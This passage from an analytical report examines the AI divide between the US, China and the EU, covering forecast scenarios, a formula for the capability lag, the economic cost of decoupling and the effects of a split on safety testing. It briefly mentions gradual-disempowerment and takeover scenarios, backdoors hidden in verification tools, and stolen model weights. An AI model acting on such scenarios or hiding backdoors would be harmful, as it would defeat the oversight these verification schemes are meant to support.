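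- In Diplomacy, the leading American company voluntarily gives its newest model to the government for testing around the end of 2026. The executive order of June 2026 asked developers to do much the same. The international cooperation that follows in the story has not begun.
- Takeoff puts a Chinese developer of open models just behind the top three American companies by mid-2026, which is close to what happened. But it also has the EU moving towards China, and the EU signed the Pax Silica declaration instead.

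Events so far look most like Takeoff in the speed of progress and the size of China's lag. This resemblance does not make its later chapters likely, because they depend on AI taking over nearly all AI research by 2028.

### A market with many suppliers

Chatham House expects more countries to build competitive AI industries. Its researchers identified four trends from 2025 and early 2026 in a literature review and tested them with experts: governments are spending more on military AI, technology companies are working more closely with their own governments, many countries want to depend less on foreign suppliers, and investors doubt that spending on frontier models will pay off. A fall in the market could shift attention to cheaper open models.

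Chatham House divides the AI race into three races: building the most advanced models, spreading AI through the economy, and finding uses for it. China and smaller countries have better chances in the last two. The forecast therefore depends on customers accepting models that are "good enough".

Mistral's customers are some evidence for this, since banks and shipping companies already use its weaker models for everyday work. But a country can use AI well without producing much of it. American companies dominate Europe's cloud market, for example, and a market with many sellers of AI applications could still depend on American chips and on American or Chinese models.

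Chatham House also considers a world in which some markets permanently use less advanced AI than others, much as technology divided along political lines during the Cold War. It thinks this is possible but less likely, because domestic suppliers should improve as they grow. The estimates for the EU below give less reason for optimism.

### Whether the divergence is irreversible

Lin and colleagues drew on policy documents and data on technical performance and industry. They concluded that the United States leads in foundation models and chip design, China in rapid commercial use, and the EU in trustworthy AI and regulatory standards. They expect the three to move further apart and recommend "managed coexistence".

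Their use of "irreversible" relies on path dependence, in which early choices make it harder to change course later. The Soviet bloc's investment in copies of IBM machines is an example. But even choices that are hard to reverse can be undone. The United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before its Civil War and later moved to one standard. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses this case to show how much a single political event can change.

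Converting AI software to run on different chips is easier than converting railway track to a different gauge. Huawei designed its newest chips to support Nvidia's style of programming, and AMD adapts Chinese models to its own chips. A region that fell behind because it lacked advanced factories would need many years to recover, but the delay would come from that shortage rather than from its choice of standard.

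### Split hardware and shared models

Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, expects chips and data centres to split while models continue to cross borders, according to Caixin Global. She argues that a government can control chips but not published weights, and that distillation leaves almost no trace. She considers this outcome the worst of both worlds, because countries would pay for duplicate hardware and still not get the security they wanted.

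Countries without chips of their own would remain dependent under such a split. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) call this the "N-2 problem" in *Programmable Sovereignty*. If sovereignty means building and owning the whole AI stack, they argue, only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China can have it. They propose that the other countries coordinate what each specialises in.

Of the published scenarios, this one fits the evidence from 2022 to 2026 best. Chip controls have left China with much less computing power, while American and Chinese developers have kept learning from each other's models. But the scenario depends on developers continuing to release their best work. If American companies kept their strongest models for internal use and Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the model layer could split too.

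### Whether AI spreads evenly across political systems

In scenarios of gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose control of their economy, culture and government as AI takes over more decisions. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that these scenarios, like many others, treat the world as one society that adopts AI at one speed. He argues that institutions will make countries' paths diverge. The EU's social security and labour laws might soften the loss of jobs, and the Chinese Communist Party could slow the use of AI or control what people hear about it. Workers and voters may also resist, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812.

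The objection is strong against a scenario that predicts the same loss of control everywhere, but weaker against the scenarios in this section, which are mostly about differences between regions. Jedlička himself credits *AI 2027* with describing development at several speeds. CFG also describes unemployment rising fastest in countries with weak labour protection, and a movement of people who refuse to use AI becoming a force in European politics.

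Part of the objection still applies to these scenarios. CFG mostly treats the EU as a single actor, although member states disagree about American technology and each would set its own requirements for cloud providers. *AI 2027* gives little detail on how ordinary Chinese or American institutions would adopt the technology. Jedlička's own expectations also need testing. European labour law might protect workers from AI, or it might only delay job losses.

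Jedlička focuses mainly on how societies adopt AI, while most estimates of the gap between countries compare their best models. A country could be four months behind in models and ten years behind in using them in hospitals. The calculation below covers only models.

### A formula for the production gap

A region's production gap depends on how much computing power its developers have and how well they use it. Effective computing power is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. For example, if a new algorithm gets the same result with a third of the computation, effective computing power triples without any new chips.

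Suppose the leader's effective computing power grows by a factor of g each year and the follower's by a factor of h, and the leader starts with r times as much. The lag after t years is the time since the leader had as much as the follower has now:

L = (ln r + t × ln(g/h)) ÷ ln g

L is in years and ln is the natural logarithm. The first part of the formula, ln r ÷ ln g, is the starting lag, and the rest is the lag added by the difference in growth.

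If r = 8 and g = h = 12, which could mean that hardware grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the lag is ln 8 ÷ ln 12, or 0.84 years (about 10 months). The lag stays constant because the follower always has an eighth of the leader's computing power, and the leader always takes about 10 months to grow eightfold.

If the follower's computing power grows by a factor of 8 a year instead of 12, its lag increases by about two months a year and reaches 20 months after five years. The ratio of the leader's computing power to the follower's grows much faster, from 8 to 61, so a lag that seems modest in months can mean a very large gap between them.

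### How far behind China is now

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Ahmed (2026) estimates in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be as long as nine months, and blames export controls, immature Chinese chip technology and a crackdown on distillation.

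Other measures make the gap look smaller. Stanford's AI Index described it as "effectively closed" and found that the United States and China had repeatedly traded the lead since early 2025, according to Business Today (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the difference at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. These figures are consistent with a lag of several months, because a few percent on a test can take months to gain.

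Even converting the gap into months depends on the method. Models come out weeks or months apart and rarely have identical scores, so analysts can compare a Chinese model with the American model just above or below it, or draw a smooth line through each country's results. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* recommends the smooth lines because the other two methods overestimate or underestimate the lag.

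In Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average gap of 8 points on the index between open and closed models in early 2026. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take about seven months rather than the four in the title. The difference may be because new models arrived in jumps, or because the frontier moved faster than usual in 2026.

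### The gap with current estimates

Epoch AI's figures allow a more realistic calculation. Under the faster of the previous section's two growth assumptions, the world's AI computing power grows about 2.6-fold a year until 2030. If the United States keeps its share, and algorithms are assumed to improve threefold a year in every region, g is 2.6 × 3 = 7.8.

The United States has 72 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 percent, so r is 7.2 and the formula gives a starting lag of 11.5 months. The measured average is seven months, so the table starts China there. The difference could be due to leakage, efficient Chinese methods, or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which do not count towards China's share.

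China's future growth depends on which chips it can get. In the worst case, it adds only what Huawei makes:

- China had about 1.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, a tenth of the world total.
- Huawei adds 880,000 in 2026.
- Its output then falls to 1 percent of Nvidia's, as Epoch AI expects once the foreign memory runs out. If Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold a year, Huawei adds about 0.6 million in 2027 and 1.4 million in 2028.

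China's total would reach 4.4 million by the end of 2028, growing about 1.4-fold a year. This estimate leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and all foreign chips, so the actual total will probably be higher.

The EU has no comparable measured lag, so its starting value comes from hardware alone. A hardware share of 5 percent gives r = 14.4 and a lag of almost 16 months. The real lag is probably longer, because foreign companies control much of the computing power in Europe. The two growth rates for the EU come from the previous section's estimates for 2030.

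| Case | Yearly hardware growth | Lag at the end of 2025, months | Lag at the end of 2030, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| China keeps pace with the United States | 2.6-fold | 7 | 7 |
| China doubles its hardware every year | 2-fold | 7 | 15 |
| China adds only Huawei's chips | 1.4-fold | 7 | 25 |
| EU triples data-centre capacity and fills it with new chips | 1.8-fold | 16 | 26 |
| EU adds only the gigafactories and the Sines campus | 1.2-fold | 16 | 38 |

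The Huawei case assumes that the slow growth of 2026 to 2028 continues for two more years, which goes beyond Epoch AI's forecast. If Chinese developers improved their algorithms fourfold a year instead of threefold, the lag in 2030 would be 17 months, not 25.

The cases suggest that chip controls could roughly triple China's lag by 2030, but only if China gets almost no foreign chips and copies nothing. They also suggest that the EU will fall further behind even if it builds on schedule.

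### How copying limits the lag

A follower that can copy a model does not have to wait until its own computing power catches up. Its lag is at most the time the leader keeps a model private plus the time the follower needs to copy it after release. The lag is therefore the smaller of the formula's result and this limit.

The four-month lag of open models is a rough guide to how long copying takes, although their developers also do original work. The lag was three months in Edwards and Emberson's earlier October 2025 comparison. If the United States released every model immediately, a four-month limit would keep China's lag far below the 25 months of the Huawei case. Copying still takes computing power, so the limit would rise if China had too few chips to train a strong student model.

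The limit doesn't apply to unreleased models, because outsiders can't distil answers they never see. If an American company used a model internally for a year before selling it, Chinese developers could be 16 months behind even if they copied it within four months of its release. If the company never sold it, the capability could spread only through espionage, publications or departing employees, and the formula's result would apply again. Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove the delay caused by internal use. In CFG's Takeoff, the leading American company publishes the weights of a model that is already five months out of date.

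By late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far stronger than the ones they sold. Comparisons of public models therefore understate the American lead, unless Chinese developers are also holding back models of similar strength.

Copying also makes it hard to predict what would happen if the United States slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. They want American companies to be able to slow down for safety without China overtaking them. The present lag matters less for that purpose than how fast China could advance alone.

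At the American growth rate, a seven-month lag corresponds to a 3.3-fold lead. If American progress stopped completely and China could add only Huawei's chips, the formula implies that China would need roughly 10 months to close that gap. It would need about 16 to 17 months if its capability without copying were as low as its share of hardware implies. Both estimates are probably too low, since Chinese algorithms might not improve threefold a year without American research to learn from.

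### When a production gap becomes an access gap

If people lose access to the world's best model, their access gap is how far the best model they can still use lags behind it. The June 2026 order opened a gap of only about two months for Anthropic's customers, because other American models stayed on sale.

A longer ban by every American developer would leave Europeans about four months behind, as long as they could download new open-weight models. Those models might not always be available. *Did The Race Stop Being About Intelligence?* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open-weight ones, but had made no decision.

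If new open models stopped arriving as well, Europeans could keep the copies they had, but a copy that started four months behind would be 16 months behind after a year. On the assumptions in the table, Europe's own best model would overtake that copy after 14 to 19 months. From then on, the EU's access gap would equal its production gap, which could be two or three years by the end of 2030.

China is already officially cut off from American closed models, so the best models its people can legally use are its own, and its access gap is about the same as its production gap. A new American ban would therefore have little effect on ordinary Chinese users, but it could hurt Chinese developers if it stopped them from distilling American models.

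### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats growth as constant, and its most important omission is that AI can speed up AI research. A company with a better model may improve its algorithms faster than its rivals. Suppose AI doubled the speed of American algorithmic progress, so that efficiency improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, while China continued as before. Even if China's hardware kept pace, the country's lag would grow to 25 months after five years instead of staying at seven months.

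Each month of lag would also mean a larger gap in capability. A seven-month lag would correspond to a 6.3-fold gap in effective computing power instead of a 3.3-fold one. *AI 2027* and CFG's Takeoff both rely on this mechanism, which is why they treat leads that look small in 2026 as worrying.

The effect may be weaker, because researchers need chips to test new ideas. In CFG's Takeoff, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic work by mid-2026, but overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast because companies can run only so many experiments at once. China would also benefit if it could use or copy the models that speed up the research. In that case, export controls on chips would restrict China more than a ban on buying models.

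National totals can be misleading too, because a country's computing power does not all belong to one developer. If five American companies shared the country's chips equally and China gave all of its chips to one developer, each American company would have only 1.4 times as much computing power as the Chinese developer. The formula would then give a lag of about two months. China would therefore have a strong reason to merge its AI projects, as it does in *AI 2027*, but a merger would end the competition that helped its developers catch up.

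Developers also divide their chips between training models and serving customers, and they differ in talent and data. Extra computing power may improve some skills less than others. A follower might have enough chips to train one excellent model but not enough to run it for millions of people, and measuring its lag in months would not reveal the shortage.

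## What a division would cost in output and in safety

Economists estimate that a technological division between regions would lower incomes by anywhere from under 1 percent to about 12 percent, depending largely on how much trade they assume would stop. No comparable estimate exists for the safety of the systems people use, which a division could harm in some ways and improve in others.

### Where the economic losses come from

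Economists estimate the cost of decoupling by simulating the world economy twice, with and without new barriers between countries, and comparing the results.

Some of the loss comes from smaller markets and duplicated research. A company that spends $1 billion developing a product for a billion customers has to recover one dollar from each. If the market splits in half and a company in each half does the same research, each has to recover two dollars per customer. Production also becomes less efficient when factories can't buy the best foreign parts, and investors may put money where it is politically acceptable instead of where it would earn most. The loss of ideas builds up most slowly, as engineers learn less from foreign products and research.

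### Two estimates from before ChatGPT

In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues (2021) simulated an almost complete end to high-tech trade between rival technology hubs. They considered China against the United States, China against the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and a three-way split in which Germany represented Europe. They ran each split twice, once with other countries still trading with everyone and once with those countries trading high-tech goods only within the bloc of their largest trading partner.

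Economists modeled a technology split between rival hubs by combining lost trade, less efficient production and slower learning. Using patents and research spending, they estimated that foreign research had added about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth in leading countries. When they assumed that the hubs would learn nothing from each other for eight years, many economies in the model lost around 5 percent of GDP, about ten times the estimated cost of trade tariffs, according to Caixin's *IMF’s Berger Warns China Tech Decoupling Would Hurt Global Economy* (2021).

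The table shows the long-run change in output, in percent, from less efficient production alone.

| Split | China | United States | Germany | South Korea | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and US; others trade freely | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| China and US; others choose a side | −1.4 | −0.7 | −3.3 | −2.0 | +0.8 |
| China and OECD; others choose a side | −3.9 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −3.0 | +0.3 |
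| China, US and Germany; others choose a side | −2.0 | −0.9 | −2.7 | −2.3 | +1.2 |

When China and the United States separate and other countries have to choose between them, Germany loses more than either. The American demand that Pax Silica members stay out of WAICO could therefore be expensive for allies if it extended to trade. Mexico gains because it trades mainly with the United States and faces less Chinese competition there.

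Góes and Bekkers (2022), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, projected larger losses because they restricted trade in all goods and services. They divided the world into a Western and an Eastern bloc according to how countries vote at the United Nations. In one scenario, trade between the blocs almost ended, and in a milder one, tariffs rose by 32 percentage points. They projected that by 2040 Western regions would lose 1 to 8 percent of their real income and Eastern regions 8 to 12 percent. A complete split in electronics alone reduced real income by only 0.4 to 1.9 percent.

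Poorer Eastern countries lost the most because companies in the model get new ideas from the goods they import. India lost 1 to 2 percent from the direct effects on trade and 7 to 10 percent from slower learning. Latin America's loss more than doubled when the economists moved the region from the Western to the Eastern bloc.

These results depend heavily on which countries belong to which bloc. The study assigned every country to a bloc and placed India in the Eastern one, but India has since joined Pax Silica. *Playing with blocs* (Bonadio, Huo and colleagues, 2024) sorted countries by how their trade costs with China and the United States changed from 2015 to 2023, and found that about half belonged to neither bloc.

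Both estimates predate current AI, so they could be too low or too high for an AI split. If every industry comes to rely on AI, losing access to the best models could cost more than losing one type of machine. But neither study considered that a country can get foreign ideas by downloading a model, without importing goods. Cerdeiro and colleagues also left out the cost of industrial policies, such as Europe's gigafactories, that are meant to replace foreign technology.

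There is less evidence from decoupling that has already happened. ITIF (2024) summarises a study by Naoto Jinji and Shunya Ozawa, who used trade data for 89 countries from 2016 to 2022 and found that American export controls reduced foreign direct investment by 13 percent. The data cover less than three months of the chip controls.

### A 2026 model of AI investment

*Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) models companies that use labour, ordinary capital and AI capital, such as data centres, which they can buy from abroad. Investing abroad costs more as the political distance between two countries grows. Toledo and Montes-Rojas measure this distance on a scale from 0 to 1 and put it at about 0.3 today.

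Each loss is the percentage of lifetime consumption that people would give up to avoid the division. The losses in the table are calculated on the assumption that AI can replace workers fairly easily.

| Political distance | Country advanced in AI | Country behind in AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 1.35 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 3.79 | 2.31 |
| 0.9 | 1.86 | 6.48 | 4.17 |

When the distance triples from 0.3 to 0.9, the average loss grows more than fivefold. Toledo and Montes-Rojas attribute this partly to limits on borrowing. Companies reach their borrowing limit in about 8 percent of quarters at a distance of 0.3, and in about half at 0.9. When they reach it, they have to cut investment and hiring, which makes the loss worse.

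A country on good terms with both blocs gains from moderate tension because investment passes through it. For a country with Mexico's political ties, the gain is 0.51 percent at a distance of 0.3 and 0.72 percent at 0.5, but only 0.08 percent at 0.9. Countries like Kazakhstan and Singapore could also profit from the rivalry as long as it does not become a complete break.

Toledo and Montes-Rojas also argue, as part of their model, that a country can't simultaneously set interest rates purely for its own economy, let AI investment flow to its most productive use, and protect itself from foreign political shocks. Suppose a dispute between China and the United States makes investors pull their money out of Brazil. If Brazil does nothing, its currency falls and imported chips become more expensive. Limiting capital flows would protect Brazil but discourage foreign companies from building data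 centres there. Its central bank could instead raise interest rates to support the currency, but Brazilian businesses might need lower ones.

Several of these results come from assumptions rather than data. The economists fitted the cost of investing abroad to observed patterns, such as a 30 percent fall in investment between blocs. But they assumed that the country behind in AI uses half as much AI capital and can borrow less. When they made the two countries identical, both lost the same amount. They also had to assume how easily AI replaces workers. At a distance of 0.3, this choice alone changes the average loss from 0.42 to 1.02 percent.

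The paper also has internal inconsistencies. Toledo and Montes-Rojas write that the cost of investing abroad nearly quadruples between distances of 0.3 and 0.9, but their formula, which multiplies a basic cost by (1 + 0.0513 × distance), gives an increase of only about 3 percent. The average loss in the advanced country at a distance of 0.3 is 0.21 percent, yet a separate breakdown of the same case shows even the richest fifth of households losing 0.50 percent. In the proof of the trade-off, barriers to investment first make a country more vulnerable to shocks and later protect it from them. The general mechanisms are plausible, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

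None of the three models counts national security as a benefit, so their estimates of what a division would cost cannot show whether it would be worthwhile.

### How a division could make AI more dangerous

Developers who fear being overtaken by a foreign rival have a reason to shorten their safety tests. It is hard to tell how much of this pressure comes from the division between countries, because American companies also compete with each other. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models in 2026. Rivals under hostile governments would probably find such an agreement even harder to reach.

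Division can also delay or prevent testing. The EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait until September to test Claude Mythos 5, although the EU is an American ally. Open-weight models are easier to examine because a safety agency can download them without a rival's permission, as the American testing centre CAISI did with DeepSeek's. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, foreign testers would lose that option.

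Developers in one region may also repeat an accident that another region has kept private. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles. These databases therefore miss incidents that companies do not disclose. New laws require developers to report some incidents privately, but the EU and New York, for example, differ on when a developer must report stolen model weights. Regulators would need a common definition of a reportable incident before they could combine their records.

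The split in hardware could make agreements harder to verify. Epoch AI relies on packaging in Taiwan to count chips, so its counts for China will become less reliable as Huawei and its suppliers build a separate supply chain. A treaty limiting large training runs would then depend more on inspections, or on monitoring devices that work with both Chinese and American chips.

### How a division could make AI safer

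If every hospital and power company used the same model, one flaw could affect them all. Separately developed models are less likely to fail in the same way. But today's models are only partly separate. Chinese developers train on American models' answers and American companies build on Chinese weights, so weaknesses could spread along with skills. A division would protect best against shared flaws if it also stopped this copying, which governments have not managed to do.

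Different rules could help regulators learn what works. For example, they could compare California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents with New York's 72-hour deadline to see which leads to faster repairs or more complete reports. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, so there are no results yet. Regulators will also learn from each other only if they share what they find.

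Having several suppliers also prevents one company or government from controlling everyone's access. Schmitt (2025), in *Digital Ecosystems*, argues that networks with several centres can work around political barriers, but offers no data. The June 2026 order is better evidence, because customers who lost Claude Fable 5 could still use OpenAI's models or Chinese ones. But independent suppliers also make a dangerous model harder to withdraw, because an American order that stops Anthropic from selling a model can't stop a Chinese company from releasing a similar one.

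### What rivals can share without giving away capability

Rival governments have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and both countries benefited from preventing an accidental war.

Bucknall and colleagues looked for similar opportunities in AI. They asked whether cooperation in four areas would advance AI generally, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or give a partner a chance to do harm. The table gives examples from their analysis.

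| Area | Possible joint work | Main danger | Way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | checking how much computing power a training run used | inspectors learn about security systems, or a partner hides a backdoor | develop the methods publicly and pay people who find flaws |
| Protocols | agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | countries shape standards to suit themselves | write down practices that everyone already knows |
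| Infrastructure | building a shared computing centre | a partner uses it to develop harmful AI | start with general testing software |
| Evaluations | testing for dangerous abilities | the test methods help a rival improve its models | test for false or biased answers instead |

One group of researchers concluded that verification and protocols are the easiest areas for cooperation. Verification can confirm a claim without revealing much else. The Open Skies Treaty, for instance, let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors limited to an agreed resolution.

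These conclusions are expert judgements, not measurements. All the researchers worked at Western institutions, so Chinese officials might assess the dangers differently. China could, for example, be less willing to accept inspections of its data centres while American export controls restrict its access to chips.

### What governments exchanged in 2025 and 2026

China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In September they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in the White House's use of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

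EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. Without agreed thresholds for alerts, a government could leave a serious incident unreported and still claim to have followed the rules.

Former American officials told Chow that talks would give the United States useful information about China's progress and weaknesses. This gives American officials a good reason to attend, but it could make Chinese officials more cautious about what they share. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see cybersecurity as a promising subject for talks because both countries are vulnerable.

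Scientists have cooperated more than governments have. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-authors. China, the EU and the United States also took part in the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first full edition came out in 2025. It summarises scientific evidence but does not require governments to share their own test results.

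Exchanges between Europe and the United States went further. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose founding members included the EU and the United States but not China, ran a joint pilot test in 2024. But in 2026, European officials spent months negotiating for access to Anthropic's models.

### Whether a lasting lead is safer than parity

Some people who worry about AI accidents want one side to keep a clear lead. A leader can stop to fix a dangerous model without being overtaken, whereas two equal rivals can safely pause only if each trusts the other to do the same.

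Critics reply that the trailing side will cut corners on safety to catch up. The temptation to do so depends on the size of the gap. Suppose developers normally spend three months testing a model. A company two months behind could take the lead by skipping the tests, but a company 25 months behind could not. A very large lead might therefore reduce this pressure.

The trailing side could also steal a model, as China does in *AI 2027*. It would get the weights without the developers' experience, including their knowledge of the model's faults. Soviet engineers had a similar problem when they copied Western computer designs without learning of the designs' disadvantages.

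A lead also does not guarantee that the leader will use the time for safety. By late November 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had announced a pause in training, despite their employees' fears about unreleased models.

The United States would also find it hard to keep its lead without making cooperation more difficult. Chip controls slow China down, but they encourage it to build hardware that is harder for outsiders to count. If China eventually caught up, the two countries would be equal rivals, less able to check each other's AI than they are now.
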